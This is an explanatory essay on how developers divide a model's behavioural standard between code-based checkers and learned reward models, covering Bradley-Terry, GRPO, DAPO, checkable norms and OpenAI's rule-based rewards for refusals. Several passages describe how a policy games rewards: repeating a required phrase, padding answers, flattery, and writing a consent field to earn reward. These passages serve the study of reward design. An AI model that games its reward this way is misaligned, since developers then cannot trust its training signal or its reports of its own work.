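# Splitting a behavioural standard between programmatic checkers and learned reward models

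## How checkers and learned scorers give rewards

A behavioural standard is a written set of norms that developers want an AI model to follow. Some norms are mechanical, such as "answer in at most 200 words", and others call for judgement, such as "do not mislead the user". Developers teach many of them through reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A short program can score responses against a word limit. For "do not mislead", developers usually use a second model trained to imitate human judgement. How developers divide the norms between the two kinds of scorer matters because the training algorithm receives only the scores, and each kind makes different mistakes.

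Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot that the landlord has kept the whole deposit because the flat was dirty. The tenant asks what to do and wants an answer of at most 60 words that includes the phrase "small claims court". The model replies: "Ask your landlord in writing for an itemised list of deductions. You owe reasonable cleaning costs, not the whole deposit. If the sum looks inflated, send a letter disputing it and, failing that, file in small claims court. Next time, clean before you leave; most adults manage it."

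Code can score part of this. A program splits the text at the spaces, counts 48 words and checks that this is within the 60-word limit. It then searches for the string "small claims court" and finds it. The reply passes both tests, and would pass them every time the program ran. Neither test measures whether the reply is helpful or judgemental. A learned scorer would probably rate the advice as useful but mark the reply down for its last sentence, which a list of banned terms would miss because it contains no rude word. That score is an estimate, and another learned scorer might accept the sentence as friendly advice.

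### From a score to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Each response the policy samples during training is a *rollout*, and the number a scorer gives it is the *reward*. In the *update*, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of well-rewarded rollouts more probable and those of badly rewarded rollouts less probable.

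The reward usually applies to the whole rollout. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the resulting difficulty, which is that one final reward has to supervise many tokens. In the tenant's case, if the word count and the phrase search are the only sources of reward and the reply scores above average, the update makes "most adults manage it" more likely, along with everything else in the reply.

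### Checkers, reward models and judges

A *checker* is a deterministic program that decides whether a response meets a requirement. The checker in *DAPO* (2025), a system ByteDance and Tsinghua University built for training models on mathematics, returns 1 if the model's final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and −1 if it is not. Formulas are hard to parse reliably, so the team had a language model rewrite the problems so that every answer was an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the new problem was a + b + c.

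Checkers can also give partial credit. Bista's reward for code is the fraction of unit tests that a program passes. Each unit test is a small script that runs the program on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. Zeng and colleagues describe a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in which a response earned 1 or −1 for its format. The checker then added 2 for a fully correct answer, −1.5 for a mismatch or −2 for an answer it could not parse.

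A *learned scorer* is any trained model that developers use to score responses. The commonest kind is the *reward model*, which gives each response a number after training on comparisons. People look at two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers then fit the reward model on the assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, that the chance of preferring one response depends on the gap between the two scores. Write x for the prompt, y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the other and r for the score. Then

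$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and training minimises the average over all comparisons of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

Suppose people prefer a version of the tenant's reply without its last sentence. If the reward model gives that version 2.0 and the original 0.5, the gap is 1.5, the predicted chance of the observed preference is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the predicted chance falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Training reduces the loss, so it raises the preferred version's score relative to the original's.

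The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A score of 2.0 therefore has no fixed meaning, unlike a checker's pass, and anyone who wants a pass mark for a reward model has to choose one. The formula also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people, each consistent, who rank three answers in different orders. Two of the three prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer answer 2 to answer 3, and two prefer answer 3 to answer 1. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A Bradley-Terry model can do no better than give all three answers the same score, which hides the two-to-one majority on every pair. More data of the same sort will not help when people disagree about a norm in this way.

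A *language-model judge* is a language model that receives a criterion and a response in its prompt and states whether the response meets the criterion or how good it is. Developers can state the norm in words ("Does the reply scold the user?") and, when it changes, edit the prompt instead of collecting new comparisons. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, places judges among the "generative" reward models, which write a critique along with or in place of a number. A critique is easier to inspect than a bare score. The drawback, according to Bista, is that a judge's feedback inherits the judge's systematic errors.

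In this literature, "verifier" can mean either kind of scorer. Wu notes that a reward model may also be called a verifier, and Bista divides verifiers into symbolic, learned and hybrid ones. Readers therefore have to check what produced the score in each paper that uses the word.

### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model fitted to people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), checkers supply the reward instead. The DAPO team said they chose a programmatic checker because reward models usually suffer from reward hacking. They based this claim on earlier work and did not test it by running a reward model alongside their checker. Wu describes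 a trade-off between the two approaches. Trained reward models are flexible and reusable across tasks, but they need costly preference data and are prone to overfitting and bias. Rewards that need no trained model make the process simpler and usually more stable, but they seldom carry over from one task to another.

Many RLVR systems train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. Earlier algorithms trained an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with it: the policy produces a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each rollout with its group. The *advantage* of rollout i, which sets the direction and strength of its update, is

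$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more probable and a negative one makes them less probable. Prompts differ in difficulty, and the comparison within a group allows for that, since a reward of 0.6 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another.

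The table works through groups of four rollouts, with the standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it, dividing by the number of rollouts.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.71, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.7025 | 0.00433 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

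When one rollout passes and three fail, the policy moves towards the one that passed. When all four pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the policy learns nothing from them. The formula would then give zero divided by zero, so Bista adds a small constant to the denominator to make the result zero. *RePO* (2025), a paper on reusing old rollouts, links these identical rewards to tasks that are too easy or too hard and to policies whose responses have become too alike.

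In the DAPO experiments, the share of prompts that the policy answered correctly every time kept rising, so fewer and fewer prompts in each batch contributed to training. The team therefore discarded prompts on which all the rollouts passed or all failed, and kept sampling until the batch was full. Adding this step last, on top of several other changes, raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 per cent.

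For a behavioural standard, the second row of the table means that a checker stops affecting training once the policy reliably meets its requirement. If all four replies to the tenant are short enough and contain the phrase, the checker's reward has no further effect on that prompt, even if one of the replies is sneering. A reward model rarely gives exact ties, so it can still push the policy towards some replies over others. In the last row, the rewards differ by only one hundredth of a point, but the advantages are the same as when one reply passes and three fail, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales any gap to a standard size. This is useful if the gap reflects a real difference in quality, but if it is noise in the learned scorer, the noise affects the policy as strongly as a real difference would.

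### Errors, gaming and gaps

A *false positive* is a scorer's acceptance of a bad response. A reply that repeats "small claims court" twenty times has exactly 60 words and passes both of the tenant's tests. A response that passes a checker but fails the task the checker stands for is an *accepted error*. A *false negative* is the rejection of a good response. For example, a case-sensitive search rejects a reply that begins a sentence with "Small claims court". False negatives can harm training. DAPO's default set-up penalised any response that exceeded the maximum length, even if its reasoning was sound up to the cut-off. When the team stopped training on the truncated responses, the AIME score rose from 30 to 36 per cent.

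*Reward hacking* means gaining reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the intended objective. If the people who compared responses tended to favour long ones, the reward model will too, and the policy can gain reward by padding its answers. Bista lists this among the common failures of RLHF, together with sycophancy, where the preference data favour agreement with the user. A false positive in the scorer may never matter if the policy does not come across it. But when a rollout happens to trigger one, it earns more reward than other rollouts, and training makes that behaviour more likely.

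How fast and how far that goes depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly training pushes the policy towards the responses that a signal favours. For RLHF there is a formula that makes the idea exact. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, and a coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. Zeng and colleagues show that the best possible policy under this arrangement satisfies

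$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the reference model. Take two replies that the reference model would produce equally often, and suppose that the reward model scores one of them a single point higher. With β at 1, the optimal policy prefers the higher-scoring reply by 2.7 to 1. With β at 0.1 it does so by about 22,000 to 1. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but the direction holds: the weaker the penalty, the more a small error in the score counts. The DAPO team removed the penalty altogether, on the ground that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. That is easier to defend when the reward compares integers than when it estimates tone.

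*Coverage* is the share of the standard that the reward scores. The tenant's exchange involves four norms (length, phrase, helpfulness, tone), and the two string tests cover half of them. Coverage can be low even when the checkers are always right. Zeng and colleagues recount that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with rewards computed by code, learned to reason well but mixed languages in its answers.

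### What "rule-based" can mean

The "rule" in "rule-based reward" can mean the norm, the program that checks it, or the instructions for a judge. In ordinary speech, a rule is a norm that somebody has written down, such as "Never scold the user", regardless of who or what applies it. In most papers on reasoning models, "rule-based" means that code does the checking. DAPO's section on "rule-based reward modeling" describes comparing integers, and Wu's "predefined rules" are tests of accuracy and format. Elsewhere, as in OpenAI's rule-based rewards, the phrase covers a language model that grades responses against written rules. The difference matters a lot in practice because code can apply "At most 60 words" exactly, while "Never scold the user" reaches the policy through a learned scorer, with that scorer's errors.

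### Three questions for any arrangement

For each arrangement, it is more useful to ask what behaviour training encourages, how the policy can game the reward, and what goes unscored than to rely on labels of this kind, which are a poor guide to how a reward will behave. With the two string tests alone, training encourages the tenant's chatbot to give short replies that contain the phrase, and this pressure stops once every rollout complies. The policy can game the reward by repeating the phrase, and helpfulness and tone go unscored.

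Adding a learned scorer for those two norms lets training keep changing the model's behaviour after its replies pass the string tests. Repeating the phrase no longer raises the total reward if the learned score has enough weight, but flattering the tenant might. All four norms now have a score, though two of the scores are only as good as the learned scorer's estimate of what people would say.

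## Which norms code can check

Most norms are harder to sort than the tenant's. Many combine a part that a program can settle with a part that calls for judgement, and the wording of a norm can make it look more mechanical than it is. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026), a study of rules for AI agents (models that act through software tools), says that a program can settle a criterion if a fixed procedure, applied to stated facts, returns the exact answer without interpretation. A duty to keep logs for twenty-four months meets this definition, but a duty to make an adequate disclosure does not. The definition does not depend on difficulty, since a checkable criterion can be tedious to check and a matter of judgement can be obvious to anyone who reads the reply.

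### Four tests

For someone deciding where to send a norm, the definition turns into practical tests. A norm suits code if

- its terms refer to things the program can read;
- the program has the context it needs;
- rewording the reply without changing its meaning would not change the verdict;
- a reply that passes the check nearly always serves the norm's purpose.

The last test goes beyond Rhodes's definition and guards against accepted errors.

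A norm can be too vague for code to check even when it concerns something measurable. *interwhen* (2026), a framework for checking a model's reasoning as it happens, gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a fuzzy policy rule, in contrast to a deterministic one. A server can log response time to the millisecond, but the rule sets no limit, and how soon a response is possible depends on how much work the question needs. Code could check "Reply within ten seconds". *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), a study of the instructions that programmers write for AI coding assistants, used a blunt test of whether someone could write a simple deterministic script to check each rule.

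The hard example for checking context is a rule that Rhodes took from a credit company's agent, which must not set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can read the field, but the agent writes it, so its value doesn't establish whether the customer consented. If training rewarded the value "true", the policy could earn the reward by writing it. The checker therefore has to get the context, in this case whether the customer consented, from a source that the policy cannot edit.

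Giving a scorer better evidence can matter more than making it more sophisticated. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of scoring 120 attempts at tasks in desktop software. Code that read the state of the application matched the human verdict on 113 of them, and a language-model judge working from screenshots and a record of the actions matched it on 95. Because the code had better evidence than the judge, the result shows how much a scorer gains from access to the facts, but it isn't a fair comparison of code and models.

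Most word searches miss paraphrases, as when a search for "refund" misses "we'll put the money back on your card". A check can also fail less obviously, when a model reads the text and code only processes its answer. Another rule for the credit agent forbids advice on restructuring debts. A developer can write it as one exact line, "not agent_gave_restructuring_advice", but a person or a model still has to read the conversation and fill in the value. When Rhodes had a language model do this repeatedly, it gave the same answer every time. Across the 20 criteria in this experiment, however, such consistency was no better than chance at distinguishing checkable criteria from matters of judgement. A verdict that changes with the wording suggests that a norm is unsuitable for code, but a stable verdict may only mean that the model makes the same judgement each time.

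The test of purpose can rule out a check that is otherwise perfect. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. A program can count repeated words without error, using only the reply and interpreting nothing. Yet a recipe that can use "the" or "cream" only once is not very useful, and the paper reports that models trained on such checks tended to prioritise the constraint over the recipe. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the user wanted a usable recipe or a word game. Unit tests for code have the same weakness, since a wrong program can pass all of them.

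### Eight norms for a customer-service assistant

Suppose an online shop serves customers in English and Greek and writes eight norms for its assistant. The table sorts them.

| Norm | Part for code | Part for judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 120 words | Word count | None | Checkable |
| Reply in the customer's language | Share of Greek letters | None | Checkable |
| No card numbers | Digit pattern and checksum | Disguised numbers | Checkable |
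| Refunds only within 30 days | Dates, at the moment of refund | Promises made in words | Mixed |
| A source for each factual claim | The link resolves | The page supports the claim | Mixed |
| Refuse in one sentence, without lecturing | Sentence count | Tone | Mixed |
| Ask when a request is ambiguous | Very little | Whether it is ambiguous, and what to ask | Judgement-only |
| Do not mislead | Very little | Nearly everything | Judgement-only |

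The word limit passes all four tests once the shop has decided how to count hyphenated words. The language norm passes because the shop's languages use different alphabets. Greek replies contain brand names in Latin letters, so the shop sets a minimum share of Greek letters, perhaps 70 per cent. If it served customers in English and Dutch, which share an alphabet, the shop would probably use a trained language identifier, which is an unusually simple learned scorer.

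For card numbers, the program looks for runs of 13 to 19 digits and applies the checksum that card issuers use. It doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. If the number is valid, the total is a multiple of 10. About one in ten random numbers also passes, so the check will sometimes reject a reply for quoting a long order number. It will also miss a card number spelled out in words. The shop can accept both errors as long as nothing else in the reward encourages the assistant to disclose card numbers.

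Before code can check the refund norm, the shop has to say when the 30 days begin. If a customer bought a kettle on 3 March, received it on 6 March and asked for a refund on 4 April, the request came 32 days after purchase but 29 days after delivery. Once the starting point is defined, a program can compare the dates whenever the assistant calls the refund tool. It can't so easily catch the assistant telling the customer "you'll have your money by Friday" without calling the tool, because that promise fails the paraphrase test.

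To check sources, code can open each link, confirm that the page exists, and search it for any words the reply puts in quotation marks. Judging whether the page supports the claim requires interpreting meaning. So does checking that each factual claim has a source, because someone must first decide which sentences make factual claims.

The norm "Ask when a request is ambiguous" is hard to check with code because the program must determine whether the request is ambiguous. A program could look up whether a customer who says "Cancel my order" has two open orders, but no record lists the possible meanings of "It doesn't work". Rewarding every reply that contains a question would teach the assistant to ask questions even when the request is clear. Developers can instead have people label each training prompt as clear or ambiguous beforehand, so that code only has to look for a question mark or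 its equivalent in other languages. But this check would also pass a reply that only asks "Anything else?", and it doesn't work on unlabelled prompts.

The assistant can mislead a customer without saying anything false. "Most refunds arrive within three days" may be true and still mislead a customer whose payment method takes three weeks to refund. Code could catch some falsehoods by comparing the dates in a reply with the order record, but this check covers so few of the ways to mislead that the table lists the norm as judgement-only.

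A language model can do this sorting. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses one to pick out the lengths, counts, strings and formats in each prompt for code to check, and leaves the rest to model-based scoring.

### Necessary conditions and remainders

The mixed norms become easier to handle once the shop separates what code can establish from what it can't. Let N be the set of replies that meet a norm and C the set that pass a check. The check is a *necessary condition* for the norm if

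$$N \subseteq C$$

so that every reply that meets the norm also passes the check. Failing the check is then conclusive, and passing it leaves a *remainder*, which is the question of whether a reply in C is also in N. With sources, a reply whose link leads nowhere has not given a usable source. A reply whose link works may have given one, and a learned scorer has to decide. In practice the inclusion can break down for dull reasons, such as a website that is offline for an hour, so a careful developer would check against saved copies of the pages.

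The refusal norm shows how easily a proxy can be mistaken for a necessary condition. If the shop had written only "refuse without lecturing", that would not have implied a one-sentence limit. A courteous refusal can take two sentences, and "I can't help with that, and you should know better than to ask" lectures in one. A length checker would therefore reject some good refusals and accept some rude ones. The shop's norm avoids this problem because it requires brevity as well as the right tone, and each requirement can have its own scorer.

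Developers can also make the opposite mistake of leaving a checkable condition to a judge. *PROBE* (2026) trained an "auditor" model to provoke tool-using agents into breaking any of 20 policies. During training, a language-model judge helped to score four of them, including a critical policy against changing records without the user's confirmation. The judge's flags for this policy rose from 133 to 302 over the course of GRPO training, but a deterministic test for unconfirmed changes confirmed none of them. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample of cases by hand and found that none of the judge's flags for this policy were correct. The auditor had apparently found a kind of exchange that the judge mistook for a violation. The deterministic test avoided this error here because it checked the changes themselves.

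### Rules and standards in law

Lawyers have long used a similar division. Rhodes, citing H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* and Louis Kaplow's 1992 article on rules and standards, describes *rules* as having a fixed content before anyone acts, while *standards* acquire theirs only when someone judges the conduct. For example, "refunds only within 30 days" is a rule and "do not mislead" is a standard. The parallel is limited because in law, people with time to deliberate decide in advance whether a provision should be a rule or a standard, while an agent working under rules that others wrote faces the question again with every action. A reward model also returns a number, whereas a court that applies a standard usually gives reasons that later courts can follow.

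Real regulations mix requirements that code can check with ones that need judgement, within a single provision. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two timestamps, but whether a conflict is "material" is a judgement. If the firm uses code for the whole duty, the program will clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict, however inadequate. Using a model as the judge for everything means paying to run it on a date comparison that code could do.

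The share of a body of rules that code can check depends on whether one counts whole rules or the conditions within them. In Rhodes's study, a human annotator judged that a fixed procedure could settle 20 of 53 rules (38 per cent) from FINRA, the body that regulates US brokers. Rhodes also had a language model break FINRA guidance and the EU's AI Act into 231 conditions, and a model labelled 153 of them (66 per cent) as checkable. The texts and labellers differed, so the gap between the two figures is only suggestive. Some gap is expected, though, because a rule is wholly checkable only if all its conditions are. If two-thirds of conditions were checkable, each independently of the others, 44 per cent of rules with two conditions would be wholly checkable, and 30 per cent of rules with three.

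Similarly, code can check at least part of six of the eight norms in the shop's standard, but it can fully check only three. A developer who reports that checkers cover "six of eight norms" is counting partial checks as full ones, for example by treating a working link as a source.

### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long public documents on how the companies' models should behave. Both contain a few passages that a program could apply and many more that it could not.

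The most exact passage is the definition of max_tokens in the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which the company has since replaced. It defines this setting as an integer that limits how much the model can generate. The definition passes all four tests, but it is hardly a norm. The surrounding software can also impose the limit, so there is little reason to train a model to obey it.

The same version ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. A lower-ranked instruction gives way if it conflicts with "either the letter or the implied intent" of a higher one. This is a mixed norm. The application labels each message with its source, and the model cannot change the label, so code can establish which instruction ranks higher. But whether two instructions conflict depends on their meaning, and a test that looks only at the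 words cannot account for "implied intent". According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the ranking is fundamentally unchanged in the current version of October 2026.

Mowshowitz also quotes a new rule from the current version, that the model should "treat the side effects of its actions as real" even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. No program can observe what a model treats as real, but developers could run the same task with and without the label "simulation" and have code compare which files the model deleted. A difference would be evidence of a breach, but matching deletions would prove little, since the model may have been equally careless both times.

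Another new passage, about users who might regret a decision such as sending an angry email, reads "When appropriate, GPT can surface these considerations". Code can't check this norm because any regret would come later, "appropriate" has no definition that a program could apply, and a reply can suggest waiting until morning in more ways than a program could list.

Anthropic's constitution deliberately relies on judgement, so it gives code no procedure to run for most decisions. Anthropic wants Claude to "identify the best possible action" in situations that rules might fail to anticipate, and compares this with trusting an experienced professional instead of imposing a rigid checklist. The document also includes some "hard constraints", things Claude should never do, and Anthropic says such bright lines can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable.

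A norm can be firm and still be hard for code to check. The Model Spec's red lines forbid helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction, and no user can override this. But a scorer has to understand chemistry to tell whether a given answer helps.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules in the October 2026 revision. Mowshowitz points out that the dropped material included sections called "Love humanity" and "Be curious", so although one might expect style rules to be norms that code can count, their removal is little evidence of whether the rulebook has become less checkable.

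### Attempts to test these documents automatically

OpenAI has tried to test models against the whole Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 prompts on 225 "focus areas", which are important clauses of the document, covering all the policy sections on text-only conversation. GPT-5 Thinking scores each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. Compliance ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking. Because GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, it may have favoured its own reading of the text.

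Every verdict in the suite comes from this learned scorer, even on norms that code could partly check. One prompt requires the model to answer only with a single haiku, whatever the user says, and the user then asks for three; a program could at least count the lines in the response. The suite shows that a language model can return a verdict on nearly every clause about text, which is much weaker than showing that the clauses are checkable.

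In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to 46 statements from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from the rules for Google's Sparrow chatbot, with 20 prompts per statement. Language models again judged all the responses. When each company's own model was the judge, Anthropic's model complied with its company's statements 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent.

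Neither project counted how many clauses a program could decide, so neither gives a figure to compare with Rhodes's count of the FINRA rules. Benchmarks of checkable instructions can't provide one either. For IFBench, a set of 58 constraints on a model's output, Pyatkin and colleagues kept only constraints they could easily pair with a short Python function, so the whole set is checkable by design.

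### Rewriting a norm until code can check it

Whether code can check a norm depends partly on how the norm is worded. If a program can't check "do not mislead", the shop can write a norm that it can check. A shop that used to tell its staff to accept reasonable returns may well have arrived at "30 days" this way, and it gained a norm that customers can read in advance. Anthropic favours clear rules when errors would be serious enough that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. The last condition applies to refunds, since customers will argue with a chatbot that has discretion.

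The new norm may differ from the old one, which can be tested by looking for replies that pass one and fail the other. Suppose the shop replaces "do not mislead" with "state nothing that contradicts the order record". The reply about three-day refunds would pass, although it misleads the customer. The new norm would also reject a reply that correctly tells the customer that the record is wrong, so the shop could hardly claim that this norm is what it had meant by honesty. The 30-day limit has odd cases too, such as the customer who was in hospital until day 31, but the shop can decide to accept them for the sake of certainty.

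Formal methods don't remove this gap. In *interwhen*, a language model turns each policy rule into a formal specification, then writes a checker and a machine-checked proof that the checker matches the specification. The proof doesn't establish whether the specification matches the English rule. AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent runs, offers some evidence on this translation. *NOMOS* (2026), a study of turning written policies into checks on tool calls, reports AgentSpec's figures for rules that a language model generated for embodied agents. The rules were right 96 per cent of the time when they fired (precision), and they caught 71 per cent of the cases they should have (recall).

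More precise criteria can also increase agreement without improving accuracy. Rhodes notes that more specific diagnostic criteria in psychiatry brought agreement without validity, and found something similar when asking four older language models which conditions in regulations were checkable. Given a much more detailed guide, with boundary rules and worked examples, the models became unanimous on 71 conditions they had previously disagreed about. Their consensus on these was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent where they had agreed without the guide. The answer key was a model's labels, so the exact figures call for some caution, but answering "checkable" every time would have scored 75 per cent on the same 71 conditions.

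Keeping a norm in plain English also does not guarantee that a scorer will respect its purpose. An older Model Spec required the assistant to help prevent imminent harm, but to do so with disclaimers and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that their language-model judges applied this norm literally and marked responses as violations for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls "Be honest" a good value but "not a complete decision procedure", so the document adds rules and examples for hard cases. These are meant to let one reader recognise another's answer as clearly within or outside the rules, with some judgement at the margins. This guidance for the Spec's writers is sensible for norms that a learned reward model will score, but it does not demand that norms be checkable by code. Norms checked by code need a stricter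 standard because training will reward every reply that satisfies the wording written for code, including replies that the original wording would have ruled out.

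## OpenAI's rule-based rewards for refusals

Developers can write down norms that call for judgement and train a model using a separate score for each one. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, did this for Sparrow, DeepMind's question-answering chatbot. They wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked raters to try to make the chatbot break one rule at a time and record whether it did. The team collected 14,576 of these dialogues and used them to build a model that estimates the probability that a dialogue breaks a given rule. Separate preference models predicted which reply people would like best. The reward for a reply was its preference score plus the average of its rule scores, minus a small penalty for each token and a large one for malformed text. Code computed the two penalties, and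 learned models computed the preference and rule scores. Raters who tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. When the team trained on preference scores alone, people liked the replies much better than the untrained chatbot's, but rule-breaking increased.

Sparrow's rule scores depended on people labelling thousands of dialogues. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) replaced most of that labelling with a language model that applies written rules. They studied which requests a chatbot should refuse and how it should word the refusals. Human comparisons are a clumsy way to teach this because raters fill gaps in their instructions with their own habits. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help users elsewhere.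 To correct this, a developer often has to relabel the data or collect more.

### From policies to propositions

The method starts from a *content policy*, which sorts requests into categories, and a *behaviour policy*, which gives the right type of response for each category. The simplified policies in the experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A request for malware called for a *hard refusal*, which contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who expressed a wish to self-harm was supposed to get a *soft refusal*, which acknowledges the person's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help, but gives no methods. The model was meant to comply with all other requests, including those that only resemble harmful ones, such as classifying a hateful message.

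Mu and colleagues then split the desired behaviour into 21 *propositions*, statements about a reply that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user's request or values" and "contains disallowed content". They had noticed that language models are more accurate when they judge something narrow, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when they rate a reply against a long policy.

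A language model, which the paper calls the grader, receives the conversation, a proposition and some worked examples, and has to answer yes or no. The method uses the probabilities that the grader assigns to "yes" and "no", so the proposition "the reply is judgemental" might get 0.9. The team used a grader trained only to be helpful, because it labelled disallowed content more precisely.

Ranking rules then specify which combinations of propositions are better than others. In a hard refusal, the apology and the statement of inability are required, mentioning safety policy is a stylistic flaw, an insult is unacceptable, and disallowed content is worst of all. The rules define five classes of reply: ideal, acceptable with stylistic flaws, unacceptable, illogical and disallowed. The method estimates the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions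 and rescaling the results so that the five add up to 1. A hard refusal has 20 numerical features, 15 for propositions and five for classes.

### From propositions to a reward

The rule-based reward is a weighted sum of these features, and training adds it to the score from a reward model that learned only from comparisons of helpfulness. For a prompt p and a reply (or completion) c,

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

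where R_rm is the reward model's score, φ_i is the value of feature i and w_i is its weight.

To find the weights, the team needed replies of known quality. They had a model write four for each of about 6,700 prompts. When the prompt called for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgemental tone, and one reply with the disallowed content. The weights then minimise a *hinge loss* over all pairs in which the policies rank reply c_a above reply c_b:

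$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_a,\,c_b)\in D} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

A pair of replies adds nothing to the loss once the better one scores at least one point higher than the other. The reward model stays fixed while the weights are fitted. There are so few weights that a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes.

Suppose a user asks for code that steals passwords. The table uses invented numbers and only four propositions: an apology (weight 0.5), a statement of inability (1), judgemental language (−2) and disallowed content (−3).

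| Reply | Apology | Inability | Judgemental | Disallowed | Rule score | Reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.45 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| "I can't help with that, and you should be ashamed of asking." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| The password-stealing code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −3.00 | 1.5 | −1.50 |

The reward model alone ranks the code first and the polite refusal last. Adding the rule score reverses the order, and each reply then scores more than a point above the next, so the loss is zero. If the weight for judgemental language were only −0.5, the rude refusal would total 1.10, and the polite one would score only 0.55 higher. The pair would add 0.45 to the loss, and fitting would make the weight more negative.

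With the weights settled, the policy trains on the total reward. Mu and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm than GRPO.

The rule-based part of this reward contains no programmatic checker. Anyone can read the rule against judgemental refusals and look up its weight, but a language model estimates every number that the weights multiply.

### Which propositions code could have checked

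Mu and colleagues note that a feature can be any numerical value, so a program that returns 0 or 1 could have supplied some of the features. They did not try this, but several propositions look suitable. "Provides resources" covers things like web links, which a pattern search can find, and a search for telephone numbers would have found the US hotline. A word limit would approximate "provides additional content beyond a brief refusal". Searches for "sorry", "policy" or "we" would cover much of what the team meant by apologies, references to safety policy, and replies in which the model speaks as an organisation.

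The largest grader was right about additional content 89 per cent of the time and about apologies 91 per cent of the time, so a program might have matched it without being very accurate. Phrase searches fail the rewording test and give false positives, such as counting "your code is in a sorry state" as an apology. These errors matter less for hard refusals, which should be nearly uniform under the behaviour policy. In the published samples, the trained model used exactly the same sentence to refuse a request for malicious code and a question about making a bomb. For soft refusals, which should respond to what the person has said, a list of phrases would be a poor substitute for the grader.

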